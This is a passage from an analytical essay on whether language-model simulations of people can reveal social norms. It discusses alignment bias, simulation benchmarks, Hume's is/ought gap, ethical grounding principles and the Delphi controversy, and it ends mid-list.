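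In an invented case, the base model has a character retaliate after an insult 40% of the time and forgive 60% of the time, and we assume these rates are accurate. Raters give forgiveness a reward of 1 and retaliation a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Forgiveness then gets a weight of 0.6 × exp(1/0.5) = 4.43, and retaliation gets 0.4 × exp(0/0.5) = 0.4. Retaliation's share is 0.4 / 4.83, or about 8%. It would be about 20% with a β of 1, and about 1% with a β of 0.25.

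The same arithmetic can reverse a descriptive norm. In the office kitchen, nine of the twelve workers leave their cups in the sink. If washing up earns a reward of 1, leaving the cup earns 0 and β is again 0.5, the share who leave their cups falls from 75% to 29%, or between three and four workers. The simulation would probably also contain fewer sarcastic notes. A program that learned norms from it would wrongly infer that most office workers wash up, because the raters prefer that behaviour.

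The formula is exact only for ideal training, which real training approximates. It also explains the game results only if the preference for pleasant replies carries over to the moves of simulated people. It may not, because raters mostly judge a chatbot's own replies, and they may dislike a rude chatbot without objecting to a rude character in a story. Smallville's polite residents suggest that the preference sometimes carries over. The lotteries need a different explanation, because raters have little reason to approve of one gamble over another. Shapira and colleagues suggest that aligned models do better on lotteries because they follow task descriptions better.

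### Approved conduct and textbook conduct

Shapira and colleagues use "normative" in two senses. When they explain why alignment should matter, they call behaviour normative when raters approve of it, and describe it as "cooperative, fair, and socially appropriate". When they measure normative behaviour in the one-shot games, they use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. On average, the aligned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28.

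The two standards, approval and equilibrium, conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both players defect in the equilibrium of a single game. Most onlookers, however, would approve of cooperation. If half of all real players cooperate, a model biased towards approval might predict 80% cooperation, and a model biased towards the equilibrium might predict 10%. The term "normative bias" would cover both the overestimate and the underestimate.

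The one-shot results don't settle which of the two occurred. Aligned models did especially well in harmony games (59 to 12), where even a self-interested player would cooperate, so the socially approved choice is also the equilibrium. Their lead was smallest in games such as chicken (48 to 23), where each player wants the other to give way. They won 57 to 14 in one-shot dilemmas, but that count doesn't show whether they won by predicting more cooperation or more defection. The study's main result stands, because base models predicted people better in repeated games whatever we call the aligned models' error. But if "normative" means socially approved, the measurements don't fully support the title.

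Other experiments have found errors in both directions. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three aligned models play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, told to collect as many points as possible in the long run. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so cooperating with it never made it more cooperative, but the models had to learn this from the history of play. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in published experiments, and readily forgave opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate, which the researchers considered closer to human play. These models are old, but they show that alignment doesn't make all models behave alike. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) later found that groups of models cooperate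 more than human groups and differ less from one another.

Simulated people can also err by acting more like the rational agents in economics textbooks than real people do, as the overly profit-minded players in the interview study did. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and others whose finding is its title, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. One of the lottery problems illustrates this. A player chooses between two lotteries. The first gives a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise pays $2, and the second gives an 80% chance of $7 and otherwise pays $1. The first is worth $6.80 on average and the second $5.80. A model that assumes players are rational will predict that nearly everybody takes the first, but some people will prefer the second because it pays a decent sum more often.

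In the kitchen, the two pulls would have opposite effects, so a researcher who assumed simulated people are always too nice and corrected for that could make the simulation worse.

### Describing a population and acting like one

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the share of people who give each answer, which correlation does not measure. It combined 20 datasets of human responses, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries.

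Their score uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares. In the kitchen, the real shares are 75% for leaving the cup and 25% for washing it. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 15 points off on each, so the distance is 0.15. Someone with no idea would guess 50% and 50%, at a distance of 0.25. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of the even guess)

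which gives 100 × (1 − 0.15 / 0.25) = 40. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and a worse prediction scores less than 0. The simulation in which only 29% leave their cups would score −84. (In the benchmark itself, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole dataset, because on a question where people really are evenly split the formula would divide by zero.)

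The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, about as good as predicting 60% in the kitchen. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so current models may well do better. But giving a model more time to reason didn't help much. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, perhaps because careful reasoning doesn't imitate the quick judgments many people make very well.

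The leading models were best at predicting opinions in surveys and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, which measures people's willingness to manipulate others, even the best models often did worse than an even guess. A tendency to give approved answers could explain only part of this, because the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes. They also did worse when imitating particular groups, especially those defined by religious practice.

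In SimBench, the larger aligned models beat their base versions, which seems to contradict the game results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 27.6 after alignment and 13.3 before it. This is partly because the effect of alignment depends on how far people agree. On questions where nearly everybody gives the same answer, alignment raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as answers became more varied and disappeared at a spread of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everybody agrees) to 1 (all answers are equally common). For a question with two answers, that is a split of roughly three to one, as in our kitchen example. On more divided questions, alignment made predictions worse.

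The other part of the explanation is how the researchers got the predictions. Shapira and colleagues used next-word probabilities for both kinds of model. Hu and colleagues did so only for base models and asked aligned models to state percentages in words, because that gave much better results. A simulation instead asks the model for one person's action at a time, and those actions together make up the population's behaviour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that models trained to follow instructions, which covers most aligned models, fail at this step, and traces the failure to that training. Such a model might correctly state that 75% of workers leave their cups and then, when it plays twelve workers one after another, have all twelve do the same thing. A good SimBench score therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulated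 office will behave like a real one.

The gap between describing and sampling may itself lean towards the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 three separate questions about each of 36 quantities, for example how many hours of television a person watches in a day. One asked for the average, one for the ideal amount, and one for the first number that came to mind. They then calculated how far the first number had moved from the average towards the ideal:

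shift = (average − first number) / (average − ideal)

With the randomness in the model's answers switched off, the average for television was 3.5 hours, the ideal was 2 and the first number was 2.5, two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. In 24 of the 36 cases, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. The final version of the paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), calls the process part descriptive and part prescriptive.

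The count of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model apparently tended to give small numbers whatever the question. The average "first number" was between 2.4 and 4.6 in 28 of the 36 categories, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day and 3.2 for hours of sleep. A small number automatically falls on the ideal side for anything people should do less of, such as telling lies or drinking.

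A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby, "glubbing", and gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and longer hours came with better grades. In another, glubbing was unhealthy and shorter hours came with better grades. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave a number close to the true figure in every version. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers that were shifted significantly towards the ideal, meaning the hours with better grades. A simulated person's actions are more like these spontaneous answers than like the reported average.

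It isn't clear that alignment causes this. When psychologists ask people for the first number that comes to mind, their answers also mix what is common with what is good, so a model could have learned this from human writing. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, 2025) lists the origin of the ideals as an open question. If the ideals come from human writing, switching to a base model would remove only part of the bias.

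### What personas and real data can repair

Researchers usually try to make simulated people more realistic by describing them in more detail. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, tested this approach in a real office. They recorded 43 hours in four rooms with eleven cameras, and labelled what everybody was doing as one of six activities, such as using a computer, having a conversation or eating. Then, in a virtual copy of the office, they used three models to simulate the five people they had observed most.

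The table compares the simulated days with the real ones. The first column of figures measures how much the simulated division of time between activities differs from the real one, where 0 means no difference. The second is the number of times a person switched activity in a day.

| What the simulation knew about each person | Difference in use of time | Switches per day (real: 26.7) |
|---|---|---|
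| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 13.7 |
| Profile with a self-written description of their habits | 0.24 | 15.9 |
| Profile with habits inferred from the recordings | 0.19 | 11.7 |
| Profile and two real days as examples | 0.22 | 13.3 |
| Profile and statistics from the recordings | 0.010 | 64.7 |

Giving the language model people's own descriptions of their habits helped no more than giving it their names. Using statistics brought the simulated use of time very close to reality, but in that version the program chose the activities without the language model, drawing on tables of what each person had done at that time of day and what they usually did next. The tables came from the same recordings the program was tested against, so a close match was to be expected. Even so, the simulated workers changed activity more than twice as often as the real ones, and their days were far too similar to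 one another. The experiment covered only five people from a single office, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a program can get the totals right without producing realistic individual days.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found a kind of personal information that does help. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, had them read three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then imitated each participant.

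Given a participant's initial view, five of the six models predicted the final view without leaning systematically in either direction. This is a modest success, because many participants ended with the view they started with. When the models had to infer the initial view from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six failed. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference. The models also chose neutral positions too often and changed position more often than people did, but by smaller steps. Their rankings of the comments by persuasiveness were almost unrelated to people's.

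A model with no systematic lean can still misjudge individuals. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average error of the six models, about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, because its errors in one direction cancelled those in the other. For a typical individual it was wrong by 0.82 points, worse than four of the other models. In a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from the views the last one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that even a simulation that begins with real people's views may move away from them, which they call *simulation drift*.

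Their study also contains evidence that alignment doesn't explain every failure of imitation. They tested versions of one model, OLMo 3, from successive stages of training after the base stage, and found no general trend towards better or worse imitation. This doesn't refute the game results, since reading three comments is a different task from reciprocating an opponent's moves over ten rounds. But it means researchers can't assume that a base model will be more accurate for every simulation.

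Giving a model more information about people can improve its predictions of individual answers while making its predictions of the group's totals worse. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models increasingly complete profiles of real people and had them predict those people's answers. Both kinds of prediction generally improved, though the gains shrank as the profiles grew. But in 26% of the steps to a more detailed profile, one improved while the other got worse. On a question about the effects of immigration, for example, extra details helped a Qwen model predict more individuals' answers correctly, but the share it assigned to "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, when only 31% of people had given that answer.

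Choosing relevant details about a person matters more than adding more of them. In the three survey tasks, a fifth of the available facts about a person carried about half of the information about their answer. This suggests that a simulation used to study office norms would benefit more from facts about how a worker treats shared spaces than from a long life story. But someone would have to collect those facts from real workers, and they are close to what the simulation was supposed to find out.

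Simulating a larger crowd doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues found that the totals stopped improving at around 50 to 100 simulated people. Beyond that, the random error was small and the model's bias remained. If each simulated worker is too likely to wash up, simulating a million of them will give a precise estimate that is still too high.

### Why plausible results don't validate a simulation

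Hullman and colleagues reviewed two arguments that a simulation is sound, and concluded that neither justifies replacing real people with simulated ones when testing a hypothesis. The arguments, which many researchers make, are that people can't tell the simulation's output from human responses and that it reproduces a few known findings.

The second argument has a serious weakness, which is that simulations can also produce effects that human studies did not find. In a test on 156 published psychology and management experiments, cited by Hullman and colleagues, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 hypotheses, half of them true. At those rates, the simulation would confirm about 40 of the true ones and about 41 of the false ones, so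 a positive result would not help the researcher tell them apart. The problem may be a little less severe, since 83% is the worst model's figure and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. But a researcher who checked only the known effects would have seen an 81% success rate and trusted the simulation.

A high rate of correct predictions isn't enough either, because it matters where the errors fall. Suppose a simulation is right about nine workers in ten, but its errors all show senior staff washing cups that they would really leave. Anyone who used it to study the kitchen would conclude that seniority makes people tidy, when the errors alone created that pattern. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration of this problem with a model that labelled data correctly 90% of the time. The estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals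 contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

They recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses a smaller sample of real people to measure the simulation's errors and correct for them. In its simplest form, for an average:

corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) among the people observed

Suppose that in a simulation of 1,000 office workers, 29% leave their cups. A researcher then watches 100 real workers, chosen at random from the same offices, and finds that 74% leave theirs, compared with 30% of the simulated versions of those same workers. The correction is 44 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 29% to 73%. Under assumptions such as the random choice of workers, the method removes the simulation's bias, even when it is this large. If the simulation also predicts reasonably well which workers leave their cups, the estimate will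 be more precise than one from the 100 observations alone. If it doesn't, the 900 extra simulated workers add very little to those observations.

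## Can observing what people do show what they ought to do?

Even if the correction works and the researcher now knows that about 73% of workers in these offices leave their cups in the sink, the new worker still has to decide what to do with theirs. Neither a more precise figure nor a figure of 100% would help them decide.

David Hume raised the general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), where he complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that the claim that "is" does not entail "ought" is called Hume's Law, although the meaning of the passage is controversial. On the reading in First Things' *Ought and Is*, Hume was attacking the view that reason alone discovers right and wrong, since he went on to explain obligation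 through moral feeling.

Whether or not Hume meant exactly this, the claim that matters for learning norms is about valid arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adopts a formulation by the philosopher Daniel Singer: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." "Normative" has its ethical sense here. The word "relevantly" excludes trick arguments such as "most workers leave their cups, so either most workers leave their cups or everyone ought to wash theirs". That argument is valid and its conclusion contains an "ought", but it doesn't establish that anyone has a duty to wash a cup.

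The claim still allows facts a role in ethics, because an argument that combines facts with a moral premise can validly reach a moral conclusion. But facts about people's moral opinions are not moral premises. Kim and colleagues class "Many people find deception to be unethical" as descriptive and "Lying is unethical" as normative. By that division, the ten complaints in the kitchen are descriptive evidence, just as the nine dirty cups are.

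An argument from a simulation has an extra step:

1. Most characters in the simulation leave their cups.
2. So most real office workers leave their cups.
3. So office workers ought to leave their cups.

The move from 1 to 2 is an ordinary inference about the world. It often fails, but researchers can test and correct it by watching real workers. Observation can't correct the move from 2 to 3. Kim and colleagues make the same objection to a proposal that machines could learn ethics through simulated evolution. The fact that a norm evolves doesn't make it a valid ethical principle.

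Sometimes the errors in the two steps cancel. In the invented simulation where training had made the characters too tidy, only 29% left their cups. A program that copied the majority would learn "wash your cup", which is the right norm, but it would be relying on two false premises: that most office workers wash their cups, and that whatever is common is right. With different raters, the same program would have learned a different norm.

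### Three ways to bridge the gap

A *bridge premise* is an assumption that links a fact about behaviour to a claim about what ought to be done. Adding "people ought to do what most people do" makes the argument about the cups valid. Kim and colleagues concede that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would do the same, but ask which facts could justify it. Facts alone can't, so the premise needs a moral defence. In Stable Alignment and MATRIX, the researchers' instructions to raters and critics took the place of such a premise.

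The premise "Do what most people do" often gives good results, because most everyday conduct is decent. Most people queue, pay for their shopping and don't hit anyone. But the premise fails in the kitchen. Nine of the twelve workers leave cups and ten complain about cups, so at least seven do both. A machine that followed the premise would leave cups too, even though most of the workers who do so complain about it.

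In a related pattern that psychologists call *bounded ethicality*, people act against their own moral convictions, often without noticing. Kim and colleagues give the example of unconscious associations about gender and race that lead to discriminatory hiring. If a manager with these associations sincerely believes in equal treatment, a system trained on the manager's decisions would learn to discriminate without learning that belief.

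We could instead say that people ought to do what their group enforces. This gives the right answer about the cups. The next section covers how well visible sanctions reveal a group's rules, so here we assume that a program can infer the rules from them perfectly. Suppose that the staff at an engineering firm always stop speaking to anyone who reports a faked safety test, and that newcomers learn the rule within weeks. By this premise, an engineer who discovers a faked test ought to keep quiet. The enforcement does give the engineer a self-interested reason to do so, but it does nothing to protect the people who will rely on the product.

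A more attractive premise is that people ought to do what they would endorse on reflection, if they knew the facts and set aside their own advantage. Most of the engineers would probably then give up their rule, and the office might reconsider making the intern wash everybody's cups. This idea is supported by a respected method, John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which people compare their judgments about cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit.

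But people rely on their existing beliefs when they reflect. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a whole age can share a belief that almost nobody can escape and that later seems absurd. A slaveholder in 1800 who reflected calmly with other slaveholders might still have approved of slavery. A defender of the premise can reply that he didn't reflect well enough, for example because he never took the slaves' interests seriously. That is surely true, but this reply builds a moral requirement into the definition of good reflection. Training in reflection may not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgments were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's.

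There is also the practical problem that a simulation shows what characters do and say, not what real people would endorse under ideal conditions. Researchers could have the characters deliberate, but the result would be a language model's guess at the outcome of ideal reflection. There is nothing to compare that guess with, because no real group has reflected ideally.

### An independent ethical test

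The remaining bridge premise is that people ought to do what passes an ethical test justified independently of the observed behaviour. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker distinguished two forms of value alignment in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In their 2021 paper, they worked out how to anchor observation in ethical principles.

Kim and colleagues test an *action plan*, which consists of an action together with the reasons a person takes to justify it. Their main example is someone who steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. The *generalization principle* requires that a person's reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. In symbols, a plan of agent *a* passes if

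◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C stands for the reasons and A for the action. The arrow means that a person regards the reasons as justifying the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So the thief would have to believe that everybody who wants a watch and can get away with stealing one could do so, while the thief still gets away with it. The thief can't rationally believe this, because shops would lock up their watches, so the plan fails.

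Kim and colleagues call the formula, filled in for a particular plan, a *test proposition*. Ethical theory requires that the proposition be true, and observation shows whether it is. For the watch, a researcher might ask shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. Kim and colleagues also discuss an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it gets the ambulance there sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might stop making way, and then the siren would no longer save time. Whether they would is a question about behaviour, so an accurate simulation of drivers could help to answer it without containing any ethics.

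Suppose a worker leaves a cup in the kitchen sink because it saves a minute and the kitchen stays pleasant anyway. If everybody with that reason did the same, the kitchen would not stay pleasant, so the plan fails. The same plan might pass in an office where a paid cleaner empties the sink every hour.

One of two further principles, the *utilitarian principle*, requires that an action produce at least as much total well-being as any other available action that satisfies the other principles. With the figures given at the start, the total bother that a dirty cup causes the twelve workers outweighs the effort of washing it, so washing it produces more well-being.

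The *autonomy principle* forbids plans that conflict with someone else's ethical plans without their informed consent. The office's plan to keep the intern at the sink until six conflicts with the intern's plan to catch the 5:30 train, so the office's plan fails, however many people support it. It might pass if the intern had known about the cups when accepting the job. The principle does allow some uses of force. Kim and colleagues describe a pedestrian who plans to cross the road if no cars are coming, but hasn't noticed that one is. Pulling her back doesn't conflict with her plan, because she didn't plan to cross in front of a car.

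The three principles are necessary conditions, so an action that fails any of them is wrong, but one that passes all three may not be a duty. An action is a duty only when every alternative fails. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Braking might cause a collision with the second car, but failing to brake is bound to conflict with the pedestrian's plans, so the driver must brake.

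Of the four premises, only this one can be used to condemn a practice that everyone follows, enforces and likes. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the test. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to prove their principles, only to show how principles and observation fit together. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, points out that choosing an ethical theory is itself a value judgement, and that many researchers now combine several theories because each has weaknesses.

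The verdict also depends on a person's reasons. A worker who leaves a cup only when late for an urgent meeting may pass the generalization test, because that seldom happens. Kim and colleagues try to rule out convenient excuses by requiring the most general reasons that the person really considers sufficient. But a program can't observe those reasons when it records someone leaving a cup. In a simulation it could ask the character for a reason, but the language model would just generate a plausible one.

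### The norm grounding problem

Even a program with good principles has to connect them to the many small rules it picks up from people. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, calls this the *norm grounding problem*. The program must find a justification that leads from a norm supported only by observation to a moral first principle, or to another norm already justified in this way.

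"Wash your cup" is easy to justify by the principle that people shouldn't make others clean up after them merely to save themselves a minute. No obvious principle of that kind supports "The intern washes everybody's cups", and a principle of fairness counts against it. "Clean cups go on the left-hand shelf" has no such support either, but this is harmless because the right-hand shelf would have done just as well.

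Olson worries about *epistemic luck*. A system that learns all its norms from data will hold correct moral beliefs only if the data happen to be good, and with different data it would have believed the opposite just as readily. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. After some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day.

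Olson describes moral principles as guard rails for learning. Guard rails would allow any norm that no principle forbids, but the definition of grounding is stricter. Kim and colleagues object to designs in which fixed rules only limit what a system may learn from observation. If the system learns moral norms within those limits, it still gets an "ought" from an "is", and if it learns only facts, they don't amount to an "ought". Grounding avoids this problem because a norm has no moral standing until a person or program has found its justification.

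One could object that people also write the first principles into the system, so grounding only ranks the programmer's opinion above everyone else's. Olson answers that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society's outlook. That is probably true of "don't harm others for fun", but it helps less in deciding what counts as harm. Where a principle came from also doesn't settle whether it is justified. A programmer can give reasons for a principle, and others can dispute them, which nobody can do with the bare fact that 73% of workers leave their cups.

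### When other people's behaviour does matter

None of this makes it pointless to count what people do. In Britain a driver ought to keep left, and the main reason is that everybody else does. The argument is valid once we add its moral premise:

- Drivers ought not to endanger others without good reason.
- In Britain nearly everybody drives on the left, so driving on the right endangers others.
- So drivers in Britain ought to drive on the left.

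The same moral premise, combined with facts about France, leads to the opposite instruction. Kim and colleagues discuss a less clear-cut example. In some places, drivers on a side street pull straight into moving traffic, and those on the main road expect it and make room. Elsewhere, people consider this unacceptable and are not ready for it, so it causes accidents. A designer of self-driving cars needs to know whether local people accept the manoeuvre, because that affects how dangerous it is.

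The reason against cruelty is the harm it does, however many people take part. If everyone in the office mocks the intern's stammer, it hurts no less than if one person does, and probably more. A useful check is to imagine more or fewer people doing something and see whether the reason for the norm still holds. The reason to keep left disappears if everybody switches to the right. Dirty cups are in between, because they bother people however many there are, but someone who has washed up alone for a year while eleven others didn't could fairly ask whether they still have to.

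People seem to make this kind of distinction from an early age. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children about broken rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, he and his collaborators described cases such as one child pushing another off a swing, or a child wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether it was wrong and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it or if it happened at a school in another country. By the age of four, and often earlier, most children thought that pushing would be wrong anywhere, whatever the principal said, because it hurts. They thought that wearing pyjamas, chewing gum and calling the teacher by her first name were wrong only where there was a rule against them. Earlier psychologists, including Jean Piaget, had thought that young children treat all rules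 alike, as orders from adults.

Olson proposes a version for machines but does not try it on one. A developer would first train a system on ordinary judgments, then on a second set that reverses them, such as "you should hit others with a bat". The second set would also include made-up exceptions, such as permission to harm people in coffee shops. A well-grounded system would change its judgments about clothes and table manners but not about hitting. A system with no moral principles of its own would follow the new data in both cases.

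Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that Turiel's distinction fits Western cultures best, because people elsewhere treat many kinds of transgression as moral even when they don't involve harm, injustice or violated rights. Sackris goes further in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, drawing on recent psychology and cognitive science to doubt that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment. If either criticism is right, a program can't assume that everybody sorts norms into Turiel's two categories in the same way.

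Turiel's questions have a more basic limit as a way to learn norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that they separate moral judgments from non-moral ones but not true judgments from false ones, and that some researchers have written as though they did both. Someone who believes that people of different races must never marry, whatever the law says and in every country, answers the questions about authority and place exactly as children do about the swing. That belief is a moral judgment, but a badly mistaken one. The distinction can help a program guess which norms depend on local practice, but it can't show whether the other norms are right.

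### Delphi and its critics

A program might avoid the problem with learning from behaviour by learning directly from people's moral judgments. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a 2021 model trained on 1.7 million such judgments. The model is out of date, but the dispute about it applies to any system that learns from collected opinions.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because its training data support claims such as "people think abandoning babies is bad". This differs from "abandoning babies is bad", even though nearly everyone accepts both. They add that what people think is right can differ from what is right, and give the example of smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world.

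The Allen Institute for AI was less careful when it presented Delphi to the public, initially billing it as a "moral machine", according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Visitors to its website could type in any situation and get a verdict such as "It's wrong". They soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the institute added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues themselves report that Delphi called genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, and torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it.

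Talat and colleagues argue that the descriptive label doesn't fit. A moral judgment ranks some ways of acting above others, so a model that issues such judgments is normative whatever its developers intend. They also object to averaging people's moral opinions. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check by weighing the ox. Moral answers can't be checked that way, and the majority may be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They argue that societies improve their ethics through open disagreement, as they did over slavery, and that a machine that delivers the average opinion as a verdict leaves no room for such disagreement.

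In their reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries for their moral views since 1981. Its researchers publish the most common answers without endorsing them. Anyone who says that people should follow Delphi's answers needs further arguments. Jiang and colleagues say that they offer none and that they oppose using the model for real decisions. Talat and colleagues had also complained that a system built from conflicting judgments would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers always start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, much as scientists start from conflicting measurements. That seems right, though they admit that Delphi doesn't do this.

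A survey reports that, say, 80% of respondents call something wrong, whereas Delphi printed "It's wrong" without mentioning the respondents. Talat and colleagues are therefore right about what users saw on the website, although Jiang and colleagues are also right about what their data can support. But Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that no such model could be descriptive. An answer such as "most American crowdworkers would probably call this wrong" would be a factual claim, although some users would no doubt still treat it as advice.

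Jiang and colleagues suggest, without committing themselves to the view, that people who believe in objective moral truth could see averaging as a way to approach that truth. They use nearly the same analogy as their critics, with marbles in a jar instead of the ox. Averaging works for marbles because some people guess too high and others too low, so the errors cancel. A common prejudice is an error that most people make in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't cancel it. The analogy therefore fails in the cases that matter most, even if moral questions have true answers.

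A test using statements about human rights shows how well Delphi had learned to tell "is" from "ought". Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2% overall, and from 6.1% to 1.2% for groups defined by wealth or class. So the model had learned that people use different terms to describe the world as it is and as it should be. But both sets of answers were predictions of what people would say. To decide which answers were errors, the researchers needed the Declaration, which didn't come from the crowdworkers.

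It also matters whose opinions Delphi predicts. Talat and colleagues note that, where the original datasets give details, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American. Fraser (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers tended to mirror the principles of the groups its annotators came from. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers still mostly test a model's ethics by checking whether it matches human judgments, which suggests that the habit of treating agreement as competence has persisted since Delphi.

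### Learning expectations as facts

The most defensible use of observed behaviour is to learn what a group does and expects, store this as a fact about the group, and leave open what anybody, including the system itself, ought to do. Olson distinguishes the questions "what does this population think should be done?" and "what do I think should be done?" A hateful message on Twitter is evidence about the first question but should not influence the answer to the second.

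Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that reads sentences such as "you should not eat on the bus" and "people never eat on the bus", and fills in a form with separate entries for the behaviour, the place, how common the behaviour is and how people evaluate it. The program can therefore record cheating as both frequent and impermissible. In our kitchen, the form for leaving a dirty cup would read "often" and "impermissible", and the two entries would not conflict.

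The program also records its uncertainty. It gives each possible evaluation a range, from the share of the evidence that supports it to the share that doesn't contradict it. If 0.6 of the evidence supports "leaving a cup is impermissible", 0.1 supports "leaving a cup is optional", and the other 0.3 is compatible with either, the range for "impermissible" is 0.6 to 0.9. A range from 0 to 1 would mean that the program had no evidence yet, which is different from having evidence that people disagree.

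Even so, the entry for evaluation contains what people told the program. In the engineering firm, it would list reporting a faked safety test as impermissible. That is useful if the system treats it as information about the staff. The system could truthfully warn a new engineer that colleagues will stop speaking to anyone who reports a faked test, and still help the engineer write the report.

Norms learned in this way need only be accurate, so a simulation could in principle supply them, subject to all the difficulties of inferring real behaviour from simulated behaviour. But a system that acts can't leave the question open for long. If the new engineer asks an assistant for advice, the assistant has to recommend something or refuse, and either way its developers need a bridge premise they are willing to defend.

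## What evidence separates a norm from a habit?

Before a system can record a group's expectations as facts, it has to find out which of the group's regular behaviours are expected. Suppose everyone in an office puts clean cups on the left-hand shelf, although the right-hand shelf is empty and just as easy to reach. A new worker will see hundreds of cups go to the left, which fits three explanations equally well. There may be a norm, in which case colleagues would object to a cup on the right. The workers may just have a habit that began when the right-hand shelf was broken. Or they may all like how the cups look on the left-hand shelf, by the window.

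Surroundings can also make everyone act alike. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink from one water source. They drink there because of where the water is, not because other animals expect it. Even copying may not be enough for a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses an experiment in which female fruit flies watched another female mate and afterwards preferred males of the same colour as her mate. The preference spread through the population, but whether it counts as a norm depends on whether norms need enforcement.

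On Bicchieri's account, whether people follow a social norm depends on what they expect of others, whereas people with a mere habit would carry on whatever others did. The difference therefore lies in what would happen if things changed, and a record of unbroken conformity doesn't show that. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests, two of which involve changing something or starting again:

1. Does behaviour in the group become more uniform?
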